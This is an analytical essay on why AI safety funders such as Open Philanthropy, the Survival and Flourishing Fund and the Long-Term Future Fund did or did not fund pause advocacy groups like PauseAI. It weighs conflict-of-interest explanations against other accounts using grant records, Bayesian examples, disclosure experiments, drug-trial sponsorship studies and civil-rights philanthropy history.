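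He used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to look up the staff who work on AI safety grants at five funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. He counted someone as an expert in political advocacy only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including in a job that involved persuading people to take a political position. He gave partial credit for less experience.

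| Background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear advocacy experience | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minor political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives 3.8 researchers for each advocate. The ratio is only approximate, because Green-Lowe chose the weights himself, counted some recent graduates as researchers and left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous recommenders. Some of the borderline cases were unfilled jobs at Longview. But whatever the weights, he found only one person on the teams that control most of the field's money who had clearly worked as a political advocate.

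He also counted people working on AI governance in the United States and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He treated "fellows" and "policy analysts" as researchers, although some of them brief politicians, and he kept the list of names private. He left out his own staff of ten. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, while adding the 64 researchers he found at three British groups would raise it to about 4.8. Other advocates have repeated his ratio without adding independent evidence. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses the 3.6, and *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* rounds it to three.

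Green-Lowe argues that a field should have more people doing its central task than supporting them. A surveyor, for example, is useful to a thousand builders but almost useless to two. He thinks the central task is changing the companies' incentives through law, and that research helps only by making advocates more effective. This follows if, as he believes, good policies already exist and need people to promote them. Funders who think that nobody yet knows which laws would work, or that technical research can make AI safer directly, will see nothing wrong with the current ratio of researchers to advocates.

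His inference that the grantmakers' backgrounds bias them is weaker than the counts. He says he has ruled out every objective reason for preferring research, and concludes that the preference must come from the grantmakers' personalities, identities and friendships. But someone who thinks research matters most is likely to become a researcher and later to fund research, and may be right about its importance. Research also did not always do well under these grantmakers. A bias towards research should have shown up first in technical safety grants, but Peter Favaloro, who makes those grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that its giving in that area had suffered because it had too few people able to assess proposals.

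### Grants without a score sheet

Before working on AI, Green-Lowe spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Each competition had a published score sheet. A housing programme could earn up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance, for example, and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He found nothing like this in AI safety. Open Philanthropy publishes six considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighs them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave each proposal a single score from −5 to +5. One recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund told him, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me."

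Green-Lowe published Open Philanthropy's final email to him in full. Open Philanthropy wrote that the Center for AI Policy did not clear the "especially high bar" for advocacy groups that may lobby without limit. The bar was high because "heightened sensitivities" and worse tax treatment made donors' money scarce. Open Philanthropy praised the group's ideas but doubted its political skill and found its lobbying record too weak. The email is rare direct evidence of how the funder turns down advocacy, and it mixes doubts about the applicant with worries about controversy. Green-Lowe complains that it contains no numbers. A score sheet would have shown how much each consideration counted and left less room for reasons that nobody wanted to write down.

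Funding based on points for meetings held, bills edited and press mentions might not have helped Elmore, because a new protest movement would probably have scored near the bottom.

Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders a week before he published. Several sent corrections, but he said that none changed his main points. One minor correction was that his request to meet the Long-Term Future Fund's manager had gone into a spam folder. Another of the fund's managers told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, which is false, as Green-Lowe showed by linking to several examples. A better objection was that groups would pursue high scores at the expense of useful work, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior congressional staff. He replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings and overrule the total when it looked wrong.

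A third manager at the fund once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgment. That is probably true of protest as well, but backgrounds, friendships and fear of embarrassment have the most influence when grantmakers rely on judgment.

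Two of the funders had started hiring policy specialists by June 2025. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April, shortly after it rejected the Center for AI Policy, and Longview advertised for a specialist in American AI policy in June. Green-Lowe called these steps "too modest and too recent". One grantmaker warned him that complaining publicly would make it harder to recruit the politically experienced people he wanted.

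### What Coefficient paid for afterwards

A 2026 forum post, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, found little change in Coefficient's grants. Of 158 AI grants listed for 2025, the post identified only three for policy work, none of them to a group that could lobby freely. In the same year, Coefficient gave nearly $40 million to MATS and $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, both training programmes. The post attributed Coefficient's wariness of political advocacy, especially against particular companies, to "reputational constraints".

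The count was too low because the author had searched the list for the word "policy". A reader pointed out several other grants of more than $1 million, including ones to Global Shield, which advocates action on global catastrophic risks, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The post itself mentions a $3 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan group that is allowed to lobby without limit.

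These grants count against the idea that research-minded staff cannot see the point of advocacy. They fit Habryka's account better, since the money went to conventional advocates who talk to both parties. But none of the groups is known for demanding a halt to frontier AI, so a funder protecting Anthropic could have made the same grants.

Neither Habryka's theory nor Green-Lowe's explains well why, by Elmore's account, the staff would not even look into pause advocacy in 2023. A private study would not have drawn publicity, and one would expect researchers to want to study an interesting question. Going by Habryka's dates, they also had little reason yet to think the study would be pointless because Good Ventures would never fund such advocacy.

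### How reputation and company ties could reinforce each other

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic made funding protests a greater risk to his reputation. If he had paid for a march on OpenAI's offices, it would have looked like an attack on a competitor. If he had paid for a march on Anthropic's, reporters would have asked why he was attacking a company he partly owned. A donor with no stake in either company would still be criticized for funding protesters, but not on these grounds. Even a refusal purely from fear of bad press could therefore result from his investment.

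Whose good opinion a donor wants also matters. Habryka wrote that grantees had to avoid annoying Open Philanthropy's potential allies or straining Moskovitz's relationships, and he thought criticising Anthropic was riskier than criticising OpenAI. If Moskovitz wants Anthropic's founders to think well of him, protecting his reputation is much the same as preserving access.

Research culture could also strengthen funders' ties to AI companies. AI safety researchers often go on to work at Anthropic, so a grantmaker who started out in research is likely to have former colleagues there. A grantmaker who used to be a congressional aide would have other biases but probably fewer friends at the company. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

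Concern for reputation also makes a conflict of interest harder to detect. Moskovitz told forum readers that he chose to be "less legible" because critics used any extra information to attack him. He also accepted Habryka's report that his decisions had had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff, but said he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it. An employee who suspected that he would dislike a grant to PauseAI could decide not to propose it without knowing whether he would mind the headlines, the threat to his investment or the insult to people he knew.

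## How a self-interested refusal could be told from a sincere one

Nobody has disputed that Open Philanthropy turned Elmore down in 2023, but people disagree about why. The refusal does little to settle the question because every explanation predicts it. A funder would have turned her down if it was protecting Anthropic, thought protest was useless, had a donor who dreaded bad publicity, or had staff who mainly understood research.

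An ordinary foundation would probably have refused too. *Radical Fund Book Forum* (2026), published on the philanthropy history website HistPhil, describes foundations that prefer gradual to dramatic change, expertise to power, and persuading elites to building mass engagement. Foundations had these preferences long before anyone had a financial stake in Anthropic.

If ties to Anthropic caused the refusal, the same people would have answered differently without them. The question is whether Open Philanthropy's staff would have looked into pause advocacy in 2023 if its leaders had never invested in Anthropic, sat on its board or married its president. Nobody can observe that, so the evidence has to be indirect.

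### The common-cause problem

Even if a comparison found that people with ties to Anthropic think worse of protest than people without ties, it would not show that the ties influenced them. People who already thought well of Anthropic were more likely both to invest in it and to doubt that anyone should march against it, so they might have held the same view of protest without the investment.

The problem is severe here because some of Anthropic's early investors, reportedly including Moskovitz, chose the company partly for its attitude to safety. Their view of the company could explain both their investment and a refusal to fund protests against it. Similarly, if Wei Dai, who declined to invest, paid for a protest outside Anthropic's offices, nobody could conclude that owning no shares had made him willing to do so.

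Timing helps a little in telling the two apart. Open Philanthropy's preference for working with the industry goes back to 2017, before Anthropic existed, so ties to the company cannot have created it, though they could have preserved it. After ChatGPT's release and the polls on a pause, someone with friends and shares at Anthropic might have kept finding reasons to carry on when someone with neither would have tried a different approach. Testing this would require comparing people who shared this preference in 2017 to see whether those with ties were slower to change their minds.

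Comparing people with and without ties to AI companies can hide the influence of those ties if everyone compared shares a belief, such as the belief that a responsible company at the frontier makes the world safer. If the believers without ties also refuse to fund protest, the belief seems to explain the refusal and the ties seem irrelevant. But some of the believers with ties may still hold the belief partly because of them, and the comparison would not show this.

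### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations make different predictions about five things that outsiders can at least partly check.

| Question | Ties to the companies | Strategic judgment | Donor's reputation | Research culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do funders without ties act differently? | Yes, they fund protest more often | No, unless they hold different beliefs about AI | Only if they worry less about publicity | Only if their staff come from campaigning |
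| Does policy shift when ties change? | Yes, though friendships may delay it | No | No, it shifts with the donor's worries | No, it shifts with hiring |
| Does the funder pay for confrontation in other causes? | Yes | Yes, where it seems to work | Rarely | Yes, where staff know campaigning |
| Does it treat OpenAI and Anthropic alike? | No, it shields the company it is closer to | Yes, unless one behaves worse | Mostly | Yes |
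| Does it fund other harsh criticism of the companies? | Rarely, and least of all criticism of Anthropic | Yes, if the work is good | Only if the work is unlikely to embarrass the donor | Yes, if it takes the form of research |

Private gain and access preservation appear in the same column, but they predict different treatment of OpenAI. A shareholder in Anthropic loses nothing if a scandal drives customers away from OpenAI, and may even profit. A funder that wants its grantees to keep working with both companies would try not to offend either. If Coefficient turned out to be equally protective of both, access preservation would still be a good explanation, but private gain would look like a poor one.

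Most protests can't show whether a funder's refusal is self-interested or sincere, because PauseAI asks every company to stop. An Anthropic shareholder would dislike even a march on OpenAI if the marchers demanded a global halt. The useful cases are campaigns about one company's conduct, such as a broken promise or a change in its legal structure.

The common-cause problem most affects the comparison between funders with and without ties to AI companies, because distrust of the companies may lead a funder both to avoid ties and to support protest. A funder who has a large stake and still pays for protest is more informative. One such case would show that owning shares doesn't always lead a funder to refuse, though shares might still influence other funders.

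Changes in a funder's ties to AI companies are the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because the funder and most of its staff stay the same. But too much changed at Open Philanthropy at once. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board and Karnofsky left for Carnegie in 2024, the same year Good Ventures announced it was dropping several kinds of work. If the departures made protest easier to fund while Good Ventures' caution made it harder, an outsider might see no change.

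One way to test whether a funder objects to protest in general is to check whether it funds confrontational campaigns in other causes, but the cases have to be similar. A campaign to shut down an entire kind of farming would be a closer match to PauseAI than the cage-free campaigns are.

The test about harsh criticism is the easiest to bias, deliberately or by accident, because the funder's critics and defenders can always disagree about whether a report is scathing or too mild to count. Anyone who wants a fair result has to decide what counts as harsh before looking at the grants.

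### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how little a refusal should move anyone. For two competing explanations, it can take this form:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if ties decided the matter ÷ probability of the evidence if staff judged on the merits)

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that someone gives a 50% chance that a funder is swayed by its ties and a 50% chance that it is unbiased. She thinks a swayed funder would turn down a new protest group 95% of the time, and an unbiased one 85% of the time, since funders refuse most of what they see. If the funder refuses, her odds that it was swayed rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, which takes her confidence from 50% to 53%.

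Now suppose the funder cuts its ties and starts paying for protest within a year, and nothing else relevant has changed. She thinks this had a 40% chance of happening if ties were the obstacle and a 10% chance if they weren't, so seeing it multiplies her odds by four and raises her confidence that ties were the obstacle from 53% to 82%. If she looks for such a shift and doesn't find one, her confidence falls only to 43%, because she thought so quick a change was unlikely even if ties were the obstacle.

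Different assumptions give different answers.

| Assumption (illustrative) | Confidence that ties decided it, after the refusal | After the refusal and the shift in policy |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 53% | 82% |
| She starts at 20% | 22% | 53% |
| She starts at 80% | 82% | 95% |
| An unbiased funder would have refused only half the time | 66% | 88% |
| Other things changed too, so an unbiased funder had a 30% chance of shifting | 53% | 60% |

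The refusal is stronger evidence of self-interest if an unbiased funder would have been keen on Elmore's idea, so much of the dispute is about how good the idea looked in 2023. The policy shift in the last row is weak evidence because something else could have caused it, such as new staff or greater public alarm about AI.

Comparing only two explanations also exaggerates the result. Suppose the donor's reputation is a third explanation, equally likely at the start, with a 90% chance of producing the refusal and a 10% chance of producing the shift. Given the same two observations, the probability that ties explain the refusal is then about 68%.

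Multiplying like this works only when each observation adds something new. If a single early decision against protest explains why Open Philanthropy refused to fund Elmore, failed to recruit anyone else to run a protest group, and made no grants to such groups, a critic should count these as about one sign of bias rather than three. The ties themselves are also weak evidence, because the field is so small that an honest funder of AI safety might easily have known Anthropic's founders and invested in their company.

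### Experiments on paid advice

Random assignment removes the common-cause problem because the experimenter decides who has the conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment that did this with jars of coins and 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full design. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They suggested a value to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and were paid for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators were told this.

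| Average over six jars (true average $18.16) | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Advisers with a small financial interest gave advice that was 22% higher, even when nobody disclosed the interest. They had not chosen their incentives, so no earlier opinion about coins could explain the difference. Their private estimates were also about 7% higher, but this could have been chance. The experiment is good evidence that people slant their advice for money, but weak evidence that money changes what they sincerely believe, which is the more charitable accusation against Open Philanthropy.

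Disclosing the conflict made the advice worse because advisers exaggerated more. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know about it. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons for this. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice, and they may feel free to do so because the listener has been warned.

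Cain points out a flaw in the coin experiment. Students tended to underestimate how much was in the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people, kept each adviser with the same estimator throughout. It used four houses near the university that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000.

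Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to lose, when listeners can punish bad advice, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. In one of them, advisers knew a narrow range for the true answer and many gave advice outside it. Cain is defending his own findings, but the objection is relevant to grantmaking, because a funder that rejects a protest group will never learn what the group would have achieved with the money. Biased and honest staff can therefore give the same reasons with equal confidence.

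The experiments are most useful for judging whether disclosure helps. Karnofsky was open about his marriage, and the funder's policy sometimes requires only that a conflicted investigator tell the other approvers. Neither step necessarily corrects a biased judgment. The experiments are less useful for estimating how large the bias was. The advisers in the experiments earned money directly from a stranger's mistake within minutes, whereas a junior grantmaker with no shares in Anthropic gained nothing obvious by discouraging Elmore.

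### Drug trials

Medical researchers have studied financial ties for decades. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by others. The manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and for the second as low quality.

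The manufacturers' studies were as good as the others on most of the usual safeguards and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A reviewer who looked only for careless methods would have missed this bias, and someone who checks only whether a funder followed its procedures could likewise miss bias in its decisions.

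The pattern is not universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a systematic review of surgery, lists 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in that field. Five found an association and six did not, but most of the 11 used somewhat arbitrarily chosen samples. In the newer *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others.

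All these comparisons face the common-cause problem, since a company may pay to test drugs it already has good reason to believe in. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by using trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders had tested the same drugs against each other. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

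Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial than when the same drugs were tested under other funders. Holding the drugs constant matters because Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker rivals to compare them with, so a simple comparison would mix honest belief with bias. The 49% figure depends on the assumption that the trials were otherwise equally fair tests, which Oostrom could check only for features recorded in the trial reports, such as dose, length and the patients' age.

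Most of the effect came from which results companies let others see. Trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. There was little sign that companies had designed the trials to favour their drugs.

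The sizes of these effects don't carry over to grantmaking. A funder that would reject 80 of 100 protest groups on the merits cannot reject 27% more, because that would be over 100. A manufacturer also has a far more direct interest in its own drug than most grantmakers have in Anthropic. But Oostrom's method carries over well. If several funders received the same proposal at about the same time, comparing their answers would hold the applicant's quality constant. It would not control for differences in the funders' beliefs about AI.

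Ties can also influence which questions get studied, which is closer to what grantmakers do. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% looked at lack of exercise as a cause of conditions such as obesity, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Each project on exercise could have been honest and worthwhile. Any bias would show only across the whole set of projects, and a funder's choice between safety research and protest would likewise have to be judged across all its grants. But here too, the researchers who applied to food companies may have been the ones who already thought exercise mattered most.

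### Foundations and the civil rights movement

Foundations have paid for confrontational movements before. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson 2014) describes a handful that gave modest but useful support to the leading civil rights organisations. In the 1980s, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that this money mostly followed Black protest instead of starting it, and favoured the more moderate and professional groups. Jenkins and Abigail Halcli later reached a similar conclusion about social movements between 1953 and 1990, calling foundation support "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism" (quoted in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*).

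If foundations usually wait for a movement to grow before they fund it, then even a funder with no conflict of interest would be expected to refuse Elmore in 2023, when she had barely begun. Judging by the same research, a cautious funder should become more willing to pay as protest grows, probably starting with the most respectable groups, while a funder protecting a company should become more nervous.

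The comparison has two problems. Civil rights protesters had the support of churches, colleges and local organisations before foundations began funding them, whereas many of the people who worry most about AI depend on the funders for their salaries. Foundations may also have had their own interests in calming the movement, so "reactive" funding was not necessarily disinterested. Minkoff (1995) found that outside funding and the level of protest both affected how civil rights organisations developed. A movement's growth is therefore an imperfect test of its merit, since growth depends partly on earlier funding.

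In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Francis makes the more serious accusation that a single funder, the American Fund for Public Service, used its money to turn the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, away from racial violence and towards education. She calls this process movement capture. The Garland Fund, as it was known, held an inheritance of about a million dollars that Charles Garland had first tried to refuse because he despised the system that produced it. It supported labour and radical causes from 1922, and its first grant to the NAACP helped pay for a campaign against lynching. In 1930 the Fund approved $100,000 for lawsuits over segregation, including in schools, but this money did not cover work on lynching.

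She coded the minutes of about 11 NAACP board meetings a year from 1911 to 1940 for mentions of violence, education, voting and labour. Violence was the main subject every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply. On its own, this shift is weak evidence of capture, because any organisation with a large new grant for school lawsuits will spend more of its meetings on schools.

The letters are better evidence. In March 1930 Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, scolded Walter White of the NAACP for being slow to send a budget. White replied that if Ernst would explain what he was after, "I will give you what you want." He eventually sent a draft that followed Ernst's suggestions, and added that he had "no pride of authorship". Historians who had only the finished memorandum took it for White's own plan.

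John Fabian Witt, a legal historian, once argued that the NAACP had captured the Fund instead. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, Witt (2025) now calls the relationship "neither capture nor cooptation" and thinks each side changed the other. James Weldon Johnson, one of the NAACP's leaders, sat on the Fund's board and on the committee that proposed the grant, so the Fund was not simply an outsider giving orders. The Depression also complicates Francis's account, because it shrank the Fund's investments so much that only $10,000 was available at first. The NAACP's own lawyer then decided to concentrate on education because the money could not cover two campaigns.

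No one at the Fund stood to make money from school lawsuits. Witt says its conflicts of interest were ideological, because directors backed projects close to their own factions. The 1930 grant passed by six votes to five, and by his account Communists and their sympathisers on the board opposed it because they preferred other groups. A funder can therefore reshape a movement, or nearly refuse to fund it, without any financial interest. This case supports the explanations based on belief and culture at least as much as the one based on shares.

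Elmore complains that a funder ignored her, while Francis describes the Garland Fund as paying attention and wanting changes. In this respect, the Fund is less relevant to Elmore's case than to groups that do get money and might adjust their plans to keep it. Witt observes that the committees reviewing proposals to the Fund had nearly complete control over what its board approved, and that the share of grants going to insiders' projects grew over time. Coefficient's staff have similar control over what its board approves.

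### Records that would decide the matter

Francis and Witt can argue in such detail because the Garland Fund and the NAACP kept their letters and minutes and later let historians read them. Researchers have also learned about drug companies by comparing trial plans and internal documents with what the companies published. Four kinds of record could provide similar evidence about Open Philanthropy.

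Grant memos would show what reasons staff gave one another. If staff warned that Anthropic would be furious, that would come close to proving Elmore right. A careful estimate of what a pause campaign might achieve, written before she complained, would count strongly against her. Vague doubts about her experience would fit every explanation. Elmore asked informally about a new cause, so staff may never have written a memo about her, but they may have written about protest or pause advocacy in general, which would be more useful.

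Recusal logs would show who knew about the request and who stepped aside. If Muehlhauser and Karnofsky had no part in the decision, the simplest version of the charge would fail. Because the funder's policy does not require investigators to report a conflict before an investigation begins, an empty log could mean either that nobody with a tie was involved or that nobody recorded the tie.

Scoring criteria are only useful if the funder wrote them before it saw the proposals, for the same reason that medical journals want trials registered in advance. With fixed criteria, an outsider could check whether a protest group lost because of low scores or because someone overruled the scores. The criteria could also be biased, for example by giving a lot of weight to good relations with AI companies, but readers could see that. Coefficient could also run a test without publishing anything, by asking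 outside reviewers to score old proposals and giving half the reviewers a version in which the target was a company the funder had no ties to.

Correspondence with applicants would show whether staff gave Elmore the same reasons they gave each other in private. If they told her that protest was outside their remit while telling each other that it would upset people at Anthropic, she would have good grounds for calling them liars. If staff expressed the same confused doubts to her and to each other, the "nonsensical answers" may have been what they actually thought. Green-Lowe published his rejection email in full, and Elmore could do the same with any messages she has kept.

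## Which funders paid for protest and which did not

Coefficient's memos are private, but most AI safety funders publish their grants. Surprisingly, PauseAI's two biggest known contributors are Tallinn and Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic. In its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,017,000 of Tallinn's money and $480,000 of Moskovitz's for PauseAI, plus $38,000 of Tallinn's for the group's German chapter.

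PauseAI had warned that its funds would run out in October 2026 and that it could not survive on less than $300,000 a year. About $1 million a year would let it hire more organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser. The two men's contributions total about two and a half times what PauseAI had spent since 2023.

PauseAI US is not on the fund's list. In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US to "raise public awareness and build community engagement". This is the group's largest grant with a published amount. PauseAI also announced funding from the institute in the second half of 2025, without giving the amount, and advertised four paid jobs.

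| Funder | Ties to frontier companies | Grants to PauseAI | Grants to PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Main donor invested in Anthropic; co-founder is married to its president | None known | None known; staff turned Elmore away in 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn's money) | Tallinn owns Anthropic shares | $1,055,000 (2026) | Several advances by late 2024, amounts unpublished |
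| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Moskovitz's money) | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, then moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle | $480,000 (2026) | None known |
| Future of Life Institute | Tallinn co-founded it and says it has invested in AI | Amount unpublished (2025) | $200,000 (2026) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Tallinn was a large donor | None known | None known |
| Individual donors on Manifund | Mostly unknown | Total unknown | $100,000 (2024), including $90,000 from one person |

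"None known" does not rule out grants that haven't been found. Manifund could not tell how much Coefficient gives to AI safety through unpublished grants. Tax filings are little help so far, because American foundations file months after their financial year ends, and hardly any filings cover 2026 yet.

The Long-Term Future Fund's blank entries are the weakest evidence of reluctance to fund protest. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund paid 141 grantees about $5.4 million over those eleven months and approved 19% of applications. At that approval rate, it would reject most protest groups that applied even if it had no objection to protest.

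### PauseAI US's finances

In November 2024, PauseAI US (2024) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had money only until the end of the year. It planned to spend just under $300,000 a year, including $260,000 on salaries. Elmore had expected more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had already paid the group several "speculation grants" (advances made before a funding round ends) but gave it nothing in the main round.

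Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's current rules, applicants need one of these advances to be sure of consideration. If the same was true in 2024, someone with authority to spend the fund's money thought PauseAI US deserved serious consideration. Elmore says Open Philanthropy did not give her that.

Individual donors filled part of the gap. PauseAI US's Manifund account lists twelve gifts totaling $100,000, of which one person gave $90,000. That donor paid with a single bitcoin, wrote that "there's no point being rich when the world ends", and was disappointed that the big funders still spent overwhelmingly on technical safety work. PauseAI US has since stopped using Manifund because Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had worked with Bankman-Fried and was convicted of fraud.

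PauseAI US later reported a yearly budget of about $440,000 and set out to raise $1 million for 2026. The Future of Life Institute's grant would cover 45% of that budget, or 20% of the fundraising target.

When a forum reader mentioned the group's fundraising challenges, Elmore replied that it was "not particularly 'challenged' at fundraising for an org at our stage". She named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its many funders. She thought its finances were probably healthier than those of most charities in effective altruism, which in her view got all their money from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund.

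Elmore has an obvious reason to sound confident in front of donors. If she is right, though, Open Philanthropy's refusal did not seriously harm her group, but it may well have kept it small. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice about a Coefficient programme that funds projects to build up the AI safety field, puts the average grant at around $300,000. One grant of that size would have paid for everything PauseAI US planned to do in 2025.

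### A shareholder who funds protest

Tallinn's record is evidence against the idea that owning Anthropic shares turns a funder against protest. His stake became far more valuable between 2024 and 2026, so he had more to lose from a pause and more financial reason to withhold support from protest groups. Over the same period, his support for them grew from a few advances to more than $1 million.

Perhaps the shares made little difference because Tallinn leaves most of the choosing to other people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve recommenders assessed the applications. For each application, a recommender estimated how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the benefit would fall as the grant grew. Tallinn made similar estimates about the recommenders, which determined how much money each could direct.

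An algorithm then turned these estimates into grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained for an earlier round that the algorithm lets the recommenders take turns, with each one's money going to whatever that person values most at that point. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their numbers, and in 2025 Tallinn could make final adjustments.

This method favours a project that one recommender loves over one that everyone quite likes. MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, got $1,607,000 in the 2025 round. Nearly all of it came from a panel of three recommenders seeking projects that protect freedom. The six-person main panel recommended only $46,000, perhaps because two of its members, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI and may have stayed out of the decision. The fund also gives some money according to the average of all the recommenders' estimates, and MIRI got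 none of that.

A protest group divides opinion at least as much as MIRI does, so it has a better chance with a funder that needs only one or two enthusiasts. Coefficient does not require consensus either, since a grant investigator usually needs only one colleague's approval. But the investigator and that colleague both work for Coefficient and probably hope to stay. The fund's recommenders join for one round at a time, so they risk less by backing something their colleagues find embarrassing.

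Tallinn keeps some control under this method. He decides how much to trust each recommender, may talk to them as often as he likes, and can make grants that were not endorsed through the process. A commenter who seemed to know him said that he generally doesn't vote on the fund's grants, though another presumed that he could veto them. He could surely have prevented a grant of $1 million to PauseAI. Despite his shares, he either wanted PauseAI to have the money or was content to let others give it away.

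Elmore has suggested that the people Tallinn trusts "may be more biased in favor of industry than they realize", and the fund's earlier rounds give her claim some support. Its published list has no grant to either PauseAI group from 2023, 2024 or 2025, so for three years the fund's main rounds did no more for protest than Open Philanthropy did. The fund was more willing to fund lobbying, and in 2024 it gave $288,000 to Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy turned down the following spring.

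There is also an innocent explanation for the delay. In 2024 Elmore herself told a donor that PauseAI had no full-time employees, that Meindertsma was running it while also running a company, and that volunteers held leadership posts, which she considered poor planning. She recommended her own group as better run and more likely to grow. PauseAI has since hired a chief executive and a professional team, adopted a charter for its national groups, and organised the London march. A recommender who thought the group too amateurish in 2024 could reasonably have changed their mind by 2026.

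The fund also treated PauseAI and PauseAI US differently, although both groups make the same demand and a pause would cost Tallinn the same whichever of them won it. If his shares were the obstacle, he should have been equally wary of both. The fund's organisers are reluctant to pay for work that would inflame the public debate, and Elmore's attacks on others in the field may have counted against PauseAI US. PauseAI's leaders, by contrast, describe their protests as "solution-oriented and mainstream-coded". When PauseAI appealed for money in 2026, one reader objected that nobody could fairly evaluate it without understanding what the American group had done. However, PauseAI US may not have applied that year.

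### Moskovitz's change of course

Moskovitz's $480,000 is harder to explain than Tallinn's grant, because Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Coefficient's work. His money did not automatically follow Tallinn's, since more than 40 of the grants in the 2026 round came from Tallinn alone, including those to METR and to PauseAI's German chapter. Moskovitz may never have considered PauseAI individually, since he could have relied on recommenders who liked it. But his name now appears beside PauseAI's on a public list, the kind of exposure Habryka thought Moskovitz would avoid.

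He had already made a much larger gift to opponents of the AI race. In *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI thanks him for $10 million, which arrived early in the year, shortly after $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI's December fundraiser had fallen well short of its $6 million goal, and the new money roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI is a more conventional choice than PauseAI because it publishes arguments and briefs politicians instead of marching. But both groups want the same halt, which would hurt Anthropic just as much if it came from lobbying as from protest.

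These gifts count heavily against the claim that Moskovitz will not pay for anything that threatens Anthropic. They are weaker evidence about what he would have funded in 2023, because AI has since become much more capable and alarming, and many people have changed their minds. If he moved his Anthropic shares into the nonprofit vehicle before he paid for PauseAI, a critic could also argue that he began funding protesters once a pause could no longer cost him money personally. That argument assumes that concern for his own wealth had held him back.

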